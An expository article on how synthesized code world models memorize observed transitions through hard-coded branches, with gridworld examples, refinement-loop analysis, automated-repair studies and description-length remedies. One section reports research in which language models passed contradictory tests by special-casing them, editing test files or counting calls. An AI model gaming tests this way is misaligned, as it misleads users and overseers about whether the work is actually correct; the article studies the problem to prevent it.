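# Overfitting in Synthesized World-Model Code: Special-Casing Observed Transitions

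## What it means for world-model code to memorize transitions

A world model predicts the next state of an environment, given an action and the current state (a description of the present situation). A code world model does this with an ordinary program, usually in Python. People build such programs from recorded transitions. A transition is a single step, made up of a state, the action an agent took there, and the state that came next. A program can match every recorded transition either because it contains the rules that produced them or because its author, human or machine, wrote the recorded cases into the code one by one. In the second case, the code has memorized the record and is unreliable on any step outside it.

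Code world models come out of program synthesis, the automatic writing of a program to meet a specification, which may be a text, a set of examples, or both. *Narcissus* (2026) gives the usual definition for a specification made of examples, which is that a program solves the task if it returns the listed output for every listed input. Finding a program that passes is harder than checking one, so many older synthesizers search only the programs allowed by a small grammar. Recent systems have a large language model write the whole program, then rewrite it using the transitions it predicts wrongly (the refinement loop). Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues introduced the term "code world model" in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), and Tang, Key and Ellis independently arrived at the same idea in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (2024).

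The main reason to want dynamics as code is planning. A planner tries out sequences of actions inside the model and keeps one that ends well. This can take thousands of predictions, so the model has to be fast, and Dainese and colleagues found their programs four to six orders of magnitude faster than asking a language model for each next state. The model also has to be exact, because errors accumulate. A predictor that errs on 5% of steps gets a 20-step sequence entirely right only about 36% of the time. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared code with a language model predicting step by step on three small simulated worlds. The code completed all 24 sequences of 20 steps without an error, and the language model completed none of 24. But the code was produced from a written statement of the rules rather than inferred from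 transitions.

World models written as code can also need little data. Tang and colleagues' agent wrote a usable model of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needs more than a million steps. They think the language model's prior knowledge of Sokoban is an important reason. The method in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) started from ten recorded trajectories and was competitive with neural methods that had 330 times as many practice episodes. But *PoE-World* (2025) reports that the approach struggled beyond simple gridworlds when one large program had to describe the whole environment.

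*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the program as something people can inspect, replay and verify separately from the language model that wrote it. The benefit of inspection depends on what the program contains, since a reader may understand a page of recorded cases and still learn little about the environment.

### Two programs for one grid

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, uses a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Positions (x, y) count from 0, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward. The state lists the agent's position, the wall cells, a key and a locked door. Walls fill the outer ring except for the door at (9, 5), and an inner wall fills the cells from (4, 1) to (4, 4). Four actions move the agent by one cell, and a fifth picks up the key if the agent is standing on it. Walls always block the agent, and the door blocks it unless it carries the key.

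The setting resembles DoorKey, a standard research gridworld that is not trivial for real synthesizers. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) reports 57% accuracy for programs that a small language model wrote for DoorKey.

Suppose the record holds 40 moves, all on this layout. The agent changed position in 35 of them and stayed where it was in the other five. None of the moves led into the door, and the agent never picked up the key. Here are two functions that reproduce all 40 moves.

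```python
MOVES = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1),
         "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}

def step_rule(state, action):
    x, y = state["agent"]
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    if target in state["walls"]:
        return state                      # stay put
    return {**state, "agent": target}     # same state, new position

STAYED = {((3, 2), "right"), ((3, 4), "right"),
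          ((1, 1), "up"), ((1, 1), "left"), ((6, 8), "down")}

def step_list(state, action):
    x, y = state["agent"]
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    if ((x, y), action) in STAYED:
        return state
    return {**state, "agent": (x + dx, y + dy)}
```

The function `step_rule` computes the target cell and checks whether it is a wall. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rule to illustrate what such code should capture. In its version, "up" changes the agent's coordinate unless an immovable object occupies the cell. The function `step_list` stores the five combinations of position and action in which the agent failed to move, and it never reads the walls.

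We now shift the inner wall two columns to the right, so it fills cells (6, 1) through (6, 4), and run both functions on the new layout.

| Agent at | Action | True next position | `step_rule` | `step_list` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | right | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (5, 2) | right | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | (6, 2) |
| (1, 1) | up | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 7) | left | (1, 7) | (1, 7) | (1, 7) |

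`step_list` predicts that the agent will stop at a wall that is no longer there and move into one that is. It gets (1, 1) right only because the outer wall has not moved. The new layout allows 239 moves, excluding the one into the door (60 free cells times four directions, less one). `step_rule` predicts all of them correctly. `step_list` gets 38 wrong, stopping the agent where there is no wall in two cases and moving it into a wall in the other 36. Its accuracy is still 84%, even though it does not represent walls, because most moves in an open room do not meet one. `step_list` also fails in the old layout, where the record covered only five of the 39 possible moves into a wall and the function gets the other 34 wrong.

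### Overfitting, and how it differs from a memorized case

A program *p* overfits the observed transitions *D* if *p*(*s*, *a*) = *f*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a* in *D*, but *p*(*s*, *a*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *a*) for some other state and action that the environment allows, where *f* is the environment's true transition function. *Automatic Programming* (2024) similarly describes overfitting in synthesized code in general as producing the right output on the given examples and the wrong one on other inputs. The problem is older than language models. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) formalized it for a family of search-based synthesizers and identified conditions under which it must occur. *SynGuar* (2021) reports that a synthesizer still overfitted after nine examples on the simple task of splitting a passage of text into words.

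A few examples cannot settle the matter because any finite set of them fits infinitely many programs that diverge on unseen data, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, make the point for world models in particular: the programs that can replay a given log range from lookup tables to compact systems of rules. This bears directly on how people score such programs. Dainese and colleagues count a code world model as correctly synthesized if it reproduces every transition in the dataset. A table that stored the dataset would pass. (They also plan with the finished programs, which is a separate and harder test.)

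By the definition above, `step_rule` also overfits, since it lets the agent walk through a locked door. It omits a rule for doors because no recorded move touched one. `step_list` has a different fault, which is that it contains code it shouldn't. A memorized case is a part of the code that reproduces particular observed transitions and does not follow from a rule of the environment. Overfitting is a property of the whole program's behavior, while a memorized case is a piece of its text, so either can occur without the other. For example, the entry for (1, 1) and "up" is a memorized case, but it causes no errors as long as the outer wall stands.

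Omitting a rule can do as much harm as memorizing transitions. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule came into play in 2.5% of random games but decided about half of the games between competent players. A model that lacked the rule and contained no memorized cases matched every sampled transition. The agent that planned with it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

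A drop in accuracy on new data is evidence of overfitting, but either a missing rule or special-cased transitions could cause it. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, turned each recorded transition into unit tests, had a language model repair its program until the tests passed or the budget ran out, and then measured accuracy on 10,000 new transitions. For a card game called Hand of War, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. The drop was much larger for code that has to reconstruct the hidden part of a game from one player's observations. In a bargaining game, that code's accuracy fell from 100% to 67% when the hidden information was withheld during synthesis.

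### Four forms of memorized case

The plainest form is a literal branch, an `if` that names one recorded situation and returns what happened there:

```python
if state["agent"] == (3, 2) and action == "right":
    return state
```

A lookup table such as `STAYED` does the same for many situations at once. Its effect on a new layout depends on how much of the state is in the key. A key that contains the entire state, including the walls, never matches on a new layout, so the table is useless there but harmless. The key in `STAYED` contains only the position and the action, so it still matches on new layouts and the table returns answers from the old one.

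Classical reinforcement learning represented whole environments as tables of states and actions, which Ahmed and colleagues note do not scale to large state spaces. Bai and colleagues deliberately add a lookup table to their programs to recall the exact wording of replies in text-based environments. The table's keys matched only 33% of held-out transitions. Adding the table raised the word-overlap score of the predictions from 0.57 to 0.69, but agents that used the predictions to choose their actions succeeded slightly less often with the table (72.9%) than without it (76.4%).

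A predictor that only memorizes can do very well on data similar to what it has stored. Schwoebel and colleagues tested one that copies the outcome of the most similar stored transition. With 10,000 stored transitions, it predicted all eight full sequences exactly when the actions came from the same random policy as the stored data. It scored 30% on a set of probes designed to exercise every branch of the true rules.

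The next form is harder to spot because it looks like a rule. A precondition is the test that decides whether a rule applies in a given state, and it can pick up conditions that have nothing to do with the matter:

```python
if target in state["walls"] and state["key"] != "carried":
    return state
```

The agent never carried the key in the 40 recorded moves, so the extra condition was always true and caused no errors. The program now predicts that an agent carrying the key can walk through walls. This counts as a memorized case rather than merely a rule that is too narrow, because the extra condition comes from how the data happened to be collected and corresponds to nothing in the environment.

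Finally, a constant may fit a few cases and hold for no others. Someone who noticed that the bumps at (3, 2) and (3, 4) both involved column 4 might write:

```python
if target[0] == 4 and target[1] <= 4:
    return state
```

This is better than the table because it also covers (3, 1) and (3, 3), which the record lacked, but it fails if the wall moves.

The same is true of constants in formulas. One of Schwoebel and colleagues' worlds is a simulated software project in which the number of bugs grows at each step by the project's "debt" divided by a fixed number *k*, rounded down. If debt never rises above 5 in the record, every *k* from 6 upward predicts zero new bugs and fits the record perfectly. The synthesizer has to choose a number, and a wrong one will look as deliberate in the code as the right one.

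### Genuine exceptions

Some special cases are correct. Suppose the designer of the grid hides a trapdoor at (7, 3), in the same place on every layout, and an agent that steps onto it lands back at (1, 1). The state does not list trapdoors, so a program has nothing to look up. The only way to get this right is to name the coordinates:

```python
if target == (7, 3):
    return {**state, "agent": (1, 1)}
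```

This is a genuine exception, a narrow condition in the code that matches a real irregularity of the environment. It is very hard to distinguish from the literal branch for (3, 2) by reading the code alone, because the difference is in the environment. The agent stopped at (3, 2) because of a wall, which is part of the state, so the stopping place moves if the wall does, while the trapdoor stays at (7, 3) whatever else changes.

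Code can also memorize an exception too narrowly. Say the record contains one fall, in which the agent stood at (7, 2), moved down and ended up at (1, 1). A branch that fires only for the position (7, 2) and the action "down" reproduces this fall, but is wrong for an agent that enters the trapdoor from any of the other three sides. The trapdoor is also only one explanation of the fall. There might be a one-way chute between those two cells. All of row 3 might be trapped to the right of some column the agent never crossed. If the fall happened at step 23, the environment might send the agent home at that step in every episode.

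If the record has no second visit to the cell, programs built on these explanations return identical outputs on every recorded transition, so any score computed from those outputs alone must rate them equally. The 40 transitions also don't rule out `step_list`, which would be the correct program in a world where the walls are painted decoration and five invisible barriers stand exactly where the agent got stuck. We reject that world only because of what we already know about walls.

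Something outside the record has to break the tie, such as a written description of the rules, another visit to the cell, or a preference for certain programs, for example those with a short description length. None of these is guaranteed to pick the right program. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a coding agent model unfamiliar puzzle games in Python and repeatedly prompted it to replace special cases with simpler abstractions, reasoning that many models fit a small number of transitions. In a follow-up on the same games, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) warns that simplifying too early may damage a model that is partly right. For example, a simplifying rewrite might replace a trapdoor with a broader rule. Re-running the record catches this only if the broader rule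 contradicts a recorded step.

A better synthesizer might overcome this problem to some extent by guessing well. Schwoebel and colleagues gave three language models of between 7 and 30 billion parameters only transitions from the software-project world. The largest reproduced the most observed transitions, about 90%, but scored 33% on the probes, while the other two each scored 43%. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. A second experiment used no language model. It started from 108 candidate rules and eliminated each one as soon as an observed transition contradicted it. When the transitions came from random actions, two of the five true rules they tested never became the only remaining candidate within the budget. Both had a large *k*, and random actions seldom built up enough debt for *k* to make a difference.

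## How memorizing branches get into the code

A refinement loop keeps a change to the program if the program then predicts more of the recorded transitions correctly. A branch that covers only one recorded transition meets this condition just as a general rule does, and this is probably the main way memorized cases get into the code.

### One loop on the grid

In outline, a simple refinement loop looks like this:

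```python
while True:
    failures = [t for t in record if not matches(program, t)]
    if not failures:
        break                          # every transition matches
    candidate = ask_for_repair(program, failures[0])
    if score(candidate, record) > score(program, record):
        program = candidate            # keep the patch
```

The function `score` counts the recorded transitions that a program predicts correctly. Real systems also stop when they run out of budget, and many keep several programs at once or show several failures together.

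Suppose the first draft for the grid with 40 recorded moves ignores walls and always moves the agent to the target cell. It matches 35 moves and fails on the five in which the agent bumped into a wall. The loop picks the failure at (3, 2) and shows the language model the state, the action "right", the predicted position (4, 2) and the recorded position (3, 2). The model could reply with the wall rule, or with a branch that returns the state unchanged for exactly that position and action.

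The literal branch raises the score from 35 to 36, so the loop keeps the patch. It does not test the program at (3, 1), one cell up, where the same wall blocks the agent. The bump at (3, 4) comes next, and after five rounds the program behaves exactly like `step_list`. The table below tracks the program through those rounds. It also shows the program's score on the layout with the inner wall shifted two columns to the right, and how many more recorded transitions the wall rule would have matched at each point.

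| Latest patch | Recorded moves matched (of 40) | Correct on the shifted layout (of 239) | Matches the wall rule would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35 | 200 | 5 |
| (3, 2), right | 36 | 199 | 4 |
| (3, 4), right | 37 | 198 | 3 |
| (1, 1), up | 38 | 199 | 2 |
| (1, 1), left | 39 | 200 | 1 |
| (6, 8), down | 40 | 201 | 0 |

Five patches raise the score on the record from 87.5% to 100% but add only one correct prediction out of 239 on the shifted layout. The last column shows why the early patches matter. At the start, the wall rule would beat a literal branch in any comparison, because it adds five matches and the branch adds one. After four literal branches, the rule and a fifth branch each add one match. After five, no prediction on the record fails, so the loop stops and the language model never gets another prompt that might lead it to the rule.

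A literal branch is also the safest patch. If the environment is deterministic and the branch checks the entire state and the action, it changes the prediction only for the failing transition and its exact repeats, and makes all of them match. The score must rise, so *n* failures need at most *n* such patches. An attempt at a general rule has no such guarantee. For example, the model's first wall rule might stop the agent whenever it stands next to a wall. This fixes all five bumps but wrongly predicts that every recorded move that started beside a wall and succeeded is blocked. If the record has five or more of those moves, the score doesn't rise and the loop discards an attempt that was close to right.

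A strong language model would probably write the wall rule straight away here, since the state lists the walls and its training data included many gridworlds. Memorizing is a greater risk when the rule is hard to guess, and then it matters how many failures the prompt contains. Lehrach and colleagues tried a running conversation that accumulates failures, so the model can compare several bumps. They also tried a tree search in which every call starts from a fresh prompt with one program and one failed test, which gives the model much less to generalize from.

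### What WorldCoder requires of a program

WorldCoder, the 2024 agent by Tang and colleagues, is an early system of this kind, and its acceptance test is explicit enough to check for loopholes. The agent stores every step it takes, along with the reward and whether the episode ended. After at least ten actions it starts asking GPT-4 for a program with two functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. The program has to satisfy two constraints:

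- **Fit to the data.** For every stored step, the program must return the recorded next state, the recorded reward and the recorded end-of-episode signal.
- **Optimism.** From the starting state of every episode, there must be some sequence of actions that, according to the program, ends in a positive reward.

Optimism makes the agent explore. Before the agent has earned a reward, the program must include a guess about what earns one, and the agent tries it. If the program violates either constraint, the agent shows GPT-4 some of the steps the program gets wrong and asks for a repair.

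Each repair produces another program, so the agent must also choose which program to repair next. It uses an algorithm called REx, which treats the choice as a bandit problem, like deciding which of several slot machines to play. REx favors programs that look promising and programs that it has seldom tried to repair. The measure of promise is

*h* = (stored steps matched + starting states that satisfy optimism) / (stored steps + starting states),

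where the second term of the numerator counts as zero until the program matches every stored step. On the grid, with 40 moves and one starting state, the first draft has *h* = 35/41, or 0.85. One literal branch raises this to 36/41, or 0.88. If `step_rule` and `step_list` come with the same reward function and both can plan a route to the goal, both score exactly 1.

Neither the constraints nor *h* measures the program's length or its accuracy on steps outside the record. A program could store every recorded step and still satisfy the optimism constraint by predicting a reward for any action not in the record.

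The same gap weakens a guarantee that Tang and colleagues prove. If the planner is perfect and the true model is among the allowed programs, their agent reaches the goal within *D* × (*K* + 1) actions. *D* is the greatest distance between any two states, counted in actions along the shortest path. *K* is the size of the largest set of independent steps, meaning that for each step in the set, some allowed program explains all the others but not that one. If lookup tables are allowed, every state-action pair is independent of the rest, because changing one table entry doesn't affect the others. *K* is then at least 240 for moves in the original grid (60 free cells times four directions), which makes the bound loose enough for the agent to try every move in every cell. The acceptance test doesn't require rules, so fast learning has to come from GPT-4's tendency to write them.

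Tang and colleagues argue that refinement suits world models because the language model can "incrementally grow the program driven by each failed test case", and because such programs have many corner cases but seldom need intricate algorithms. Their results support this fairly well. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the program grew past 250 lines and came to include general rules, such as that the agent can't take things out of a closed container. In a version of Sokoban with added teleporters, the agent learned that a box on a teleporter disables the teleporter, which it can't have known from the ordinary game.

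Their agent also played randomly generated Minigrid levels (small grid games with keys and doors), so a branch with coordinates from one level would soon have made a wrong prediction on another. The 40 moves on the grid all come from one layout, so they would not expose such a branch.

### Records that push a program toward special cases

Sometimes no general rule fits the record, commonly because the state is missing a variable. Suppose the recorder leaves out whether the agent carries the key. At step 12 the agent walks into the door and stops. It finds the key, comes back at step 31 and walks through. The position, walls and action are the same both times but the outcomes differ, so no rule based on those three can match both steps. If the state includes a step counter, though, a branch on `state["step"] >= 31` matches both. A loop that requires a perfect score pushes the program toward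 this branch, which will be wrong in the next episode unless the agent finds the key at the same moment.

Recording the variable fixes this. For games with hidden information, Lehrach and colleagues' main method requires trajectories that include the hidden states and every player's actions. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a system for partially observable games, gives the language model a file of background knowledge, which for the video game Montezuma's Revenge includes the coordinates of the maze walls. Code built on that file will contain fixed coordinates, which are correct as long as the maze stays the same.

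Randomness has a similar effect. Suppose the grid's floor is slippery, and one move in ten carries the agent two cells instead of one. If four of the recorded moves were slips, the best deterministic rule fails on all four, and a deterministic program can match them only by adding a special case for each. When the agent repeats one of those moves, the special case is wrong nine times in ten, whereas the rule would have been right nine times in ten. In a random environment, a deterministic program's perfect score on the record is therefore a warning sign of memorization.

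Tang and colleagues list their assumption of deterministic dynamics as a limitation. *PoE-World* requires the representation itself to handle randomness. Lehrach and colleagues keep their functions deterministic by treating chance as an extra player. A die roll becomes that player's recorded action, so the transition function only has to compute what follows from a given roll. This works for card and dice games, where people know what the random events are, but it is harder when nobody knows in advance which outcomes are random.

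A long record can also contain little variety. Of the 40 moves on the grid, 35 are free moves that even the first draft got right. *Mind-Studio* describes the same imbalance in its games, where most transitions repeat common dynamics and a few rare ones show contacts between objects, new objects appearing, or controls whose effects depend on context. It scores transitions by entropy to find the informative ones and passes those to the language model.

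More data from the original layout wouldn't help much. Another thousand moves would only lengthen the table of bumps, up to the 39 that the layout allows. One move to the right from (3, 2) on the shifted layout would help more, because `step_list` gets it wrong and `step_rule` gets it right.

Finally, longer programs are riskier to rewrite. If a rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving each of a program's 20 rules, independently of the others, it preserves all 20 only about 67% of the time. Each damaged rule may stop the program from matching some recorded transitions. Adding a branch at the top of the function that hard-codes an observed transition leaves the code below it unchanged. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent adds to its knowledge only in a basic way, by debugging its existing program. They suggest building a library of reusable functions instead.

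### Evidence from automated program repair

Software engineers measured the same problem well before language models wrote world models. An automated repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It tries edits and accepts one if the edited program passes every test.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran two such tools on student programs from an introductory C course. The collection held 998 faulty versions of six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and the researchers built the other, mostly with an analysis tool, to exercise every branch of a reference solution. In the main experiment, the researchers gave the tools only instructor tests and scored the patches on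 the other suite. For each of the 778 versions that failed some but not all of the instructor's tests, they gave the tools four different amounts of the instructor's suite and repeated each attempt 20 times with different random seeds, making 62,240 attempts per tool.

In 25.9% of attempts, GenProg, which evolves patches by genetic search, found a patch that passed every test it was given. TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits, did so in 31.1%. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. Patches improved when the tools used more of the instructor's suite. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break something as to fix something.

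GenProg trims each patch down to the edits needed to pass the tests, but turning off this trimming made no significant difference to the scores on either suite. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and their results did not differ significantly from the tools'.

One example shows how a faulty precondition arises. A student's median function failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Only one of the six tests given to GenProg had a second number smaller than the first. Its inputs were 2, 0 and 1, so the right answer was the third number. One of GenProg's patches therefore returned the third number in nearly every case where the second was smaller than the first. It passed all six tests, but gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. The student's original had passed six of the seven tests in the instructor's suite, and the patched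 version passed five.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, studied patches for larger, real programs. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every test input, and they separately checked whether it was correct, meaning that it removed the defect.

| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches that only delete functionality |
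|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair (another name for TrpAutoRepair) | 24 of 24 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Part of the gap came from faulty checks. Some of the original acceptance tests checked only that the program exited without an error code and ignored its output. For 37 of GenProg's 55 reported fixes, no patch gave the right outputs even on the tests used to accept it. Qi and colleagues repaired the checks, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and ran GenProg again on those cases, but it produced no patches. One explanation they offer is that the edits available to GenProg could hardly ever produce a correct patch. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have built only three of these patches.

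The same mechanism applies to world models, because a refinement loop also uses the same data to build a program and to decide whether to accept it. The checks can also be weak. For example, a scorer that compares only the agent's position would accept a program that never updates the key.

The percentages apply much less well to language models. These tools could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program, so they could not invent a branch with new coordinates, and their bad patches typically removed code. A language model can write any branch, so if someone adds harder tests, it can add more special cases where GenProg found no patch. It also has much more information about what the program is for, which should help it find the rule. The student assignments had six to ten tests per suite, while a world model may have to match thousands of transitions. Those transitions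 constrain the code much more if they vary, but not if nearly all of them are free moves.

### Language models that can see the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives direct evidence that language models write literal branches to pass tests. It alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the task description, and it tells the models to follow the description. A program can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures cheating. In the simplest illustration, the task is to write a function that recognizes primes, and one altered test requires that 7 is not prime. A model can pass by adding a line that returns `False` for 7, which has the same form as the branch for (3, 2).

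Cheating was common on tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software with many files. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when one test had a wrong expected value, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks when one test had a wrong expected value.

When one SWE-bench test was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by special-casing it, while Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test file. A refinement loop can prevent editing by not letting the model change the recorded transitions, but the model can still special-case them. Some models also made a function count its calls and return a different answer the second time, much like the branch on the step counter.

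Several of the experiments bear on how to set up a loop:

- **Feedback.** Letting models resubmit after a failed test raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.
- **Instructions.** On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape the code around it. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%.
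- **A way out.** On SWE-bench, an option to stop and flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- **Access to tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented editing and left special-casing possible.

The feedback result comes closest to measuring the loop's own effect, which is a modest five percentage points. But the models could already see the tests before their first submission, so most of the opportunity to cheat existed before they received any feedback. Surprisingly, they cheated more on the versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating in a difficult codebase requires some understanding of it.

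These rates come from tasks that no program can pass legitimately, so they don't apply directly to world models. If an environment is deterministic and its state is complete, a legitimate program can always match an accurate record of it. The closest parallel is a record that has random outcomes, lacks a variable, or conflicts with the written rules, because no legitimate program can match all of it. A prompt that only asks the model to make the failing transition pass resembles the loose instructions. A world-model prompt could also give the model an alternative to cheating by letting it mark a transition as unexplained.

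The models are also old. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, and models from late 2026 may have quite different rates. Anthropic ran its own impossible-task evaluation for Claude Opus 4.1, but Zhong and colleagues note that the model's system card (the safety report published with it) did not disclose how Anthropic built or scored the tasks.

### Reports from world models

There is less evidence from world models themselves, and it is mixed. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a mild form of the problem in a system for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. A language model proposes functions of the state, and the system accepts those that separate recorded transitions with different effects. A function can pass this local check without improving the world model's predictions elsewhere. On the grid, a function that looks up the position and action in `STAYED` would pass, since it separates the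 five bumps from the 35 free moves.

Rodionov used simplification prompts on the same family of games, which suggests that coding agents write enough special cases to cause problems. The low probe scores in Schwoebel and colleagues' experiment are weaker evidence, since missing rules could also explain them.

An experiment by Aguilar Martín suggests the opposite. It comes close to being an impossible task for world models, though it had a different purpose. GPT-5.4-mini received written rules for the board game that left out the tiebreak, together with games played under the full rules. In ten of the 20 runs, the sample included at least one game decided by the tiebreak, so a program that followed the written rules could not match every transition. The model had up to five rounds to repair its program. Special-casing would usually have taken only a couple of literal branches, since a sample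 of about 40 random games would usually contain only one or two decided by the tiebreak. All ten programs stalled short of 100%, at between 83% and 99.9%.

The models didn't work out the tiebreak from the examples either, and giving them more examples in other experiments didn't help. Aguilar Martín concludes that they translate rules from text and do not infer them from data. This would also explain the lack of special-casing, because a model that trusts the written rules may leave the transitions that contradict them unexplained. However, the loop ran for only five rounds, and the programs that stalled near 83% evidently had other errors to fix. The result is fairly good evidence that a model with written rules doesn't automatically memorize a failing transition. An agent like WorldCoder, which starts with little more than a goal and its own record, has no such rules.

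## Description length and simplicity priors

A refinement loop that scores programs only by how many transitions they match will keep branches that hard-code observed transitions, because program length doesn't affect the score. One remedy is to penalize length. A general rule can then outscore a program full of hard-coded cases, even if both match every recorded transition.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle offers a way to set the price. It selects the program *p* that gives the shortest total description of the record *D*, where the total is

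score(*p*) = *L*(*p*) + *L*(*D* | *p*).

*L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to write the program in a fixed code. *L*(*D* | *p*) is the number of bits needed to correct the program's wrong predictions, so it is zero for a program that matches every transition. Lower scores are better.

The score also has a Bayesian interpretation. Each program has a prior probability of 2^(−*L*(*p*)), so every extra bit of code halves its prior, and the record has probability 2^(−*L*(*D* | *p*)) if the program is true. By Bayes' rule, the program's probability given the record is proportional to 2^(−score(*p*)). The lowest-scoring program is therefore the most probable, and a program that scores 10 bits lower than another is 1,024 times as probable. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same prior but makes *L*(*D* | *p*) infinite if any output is wrong, so the best program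 is the shortest one that makes no errors.

An example from Yoran and colleagues shows how putting raw data into code can lengthen a description. Their sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255 includes 22 irregular numbers and, further on, 22 numbers that rise in steps of three. Writing out either group directly takes 176 bits. In a small programming language they designed, a command that lists the irregular numbers takes 181 bits, and a command that generates the rising ones takes 24. Listing the irregular numbers in the program therefore takes five bits more than writing them out directly, because the command itself must be encoded.

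### When the wall rule pays for itself

The same arithmetic applies to the grid with 40 recorded moves. The lengths here are invented for illustration. A correction specifies one of 100 cells, one of four moves and one of five outcomes (staying put or ending in one of the four neighboring cells), which takes log₂(100 × 4 × 5), or about 11 bits. A literal branch contains the same information plus 4 bits of syntax, or 15 bits in total. The wall rule takes 60 bits. The rest of the function is 140 bits long in every version, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

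| Distinct bumps in the record | Left as corrections | Literal branches | Wall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 15 | 60 |
| 4 | 44 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 55 | 75 | 60 |
| 6 | 66 | 90 | 60 |
| 39 (all that the layout allows) | 429 | 585 | 60 |

Hard-coding a bump moves its 11 bits from *L*(*D* | *p*) to *L*(*p*) and adds 4 more. Memorizing a one-off transition therefore always worsens the score, so a loop that used this score would reject all five patches that turn the first draft into `step_list`.

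The wall rule is shorter than a list of literal branches once the record contains at least five distinct bumps. This record contains exactly five, so a synthesizer that has to match every transition would choose the wall rule over `step_list` by 15 bits, or odds of about 33,000 to 1. If the synthesizer may leave transitions unexplained, however, the first draft with five corrections is 5 bits shorter than the wall rule, and the wall rule is shortest only from the sixth bump on. Minimizing description length guards against overfitting by excluding a pattern until there is enough evidence to offset the bits needed to state it, which delays true patterns as well as false ones.

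This works only if the bumps are distinct. Suppose the agent walks into the wall from (3, 2) ten times and each failure needs its own correction. The corrections take 110 bits and a literal branch takes 15, so memorizing gives the shorter description. In a deterministic environment, counting each state-action pair only once avoids this problem.

Partly general rules can also delay the switch. Suppose the condition that blocks column 4 down to row 4, which covers the bumps at (3, 2) and (3, 4), takes 25 bits. If the record contains those two bumps and two others, this condition plus two literal branches takes 55 bits, which is shorter than the wall rule. A fifth bump requires another literal branch and raises the total to 70 bits, which is longer than the wall rule.

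The description-length score penalizes unnecessary preconditions. A rule under which walls block the agent only while it isn't carrying the key is longer than the plain wall rule and predicts the recorded moves no better, so the plain rule always scores better. The score also removes the pressure to special-case random outcomes. If four of the 40 recorded moves are slips on a slippery floor, a program that predicts a slip with probability 10% needs about 19 bits to specify which moves slipped, while literal branches for the four slips need about 60.

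### A bound on error

Short programs also come with a guarantee, known as the Occam bound. Suppose someone fixes the code for programs before seeing any data and then draws *m* transitions independently from some distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that matches all *m* transitions has an error rate on that distribution of at most

(*L*(*p*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

In the proof, a program with an error rate above ε matches *m* independent transitions with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). Setting this last quantity equal to δ × 2^(−*L*(*p*)) for each program *p* and solving for ε gives the bound. The chance that some program breaks its bound and still matches all the data is at most the sum of δ × 2^(−*L*(*p*)) over all programs. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the terms 2^(−*L*(*p*)) add up to at most 1, so the sum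 is at most δ. The argument works even if the world is not simple, because there are few short programs, and a bad one is therefore unlikely to match the data by luck.

With *m* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the grid program with the wall rule (200 bits) has an error rate of at most 14.2%. For a program with 30 literal branches in place of the rule (590 bits), the bound is 41.2%. A 5% bound would require about 2,800 transitions for the shorter program and 8,200 for the longer one. With only 40 transitions, both bounds are far above 100% and useless.

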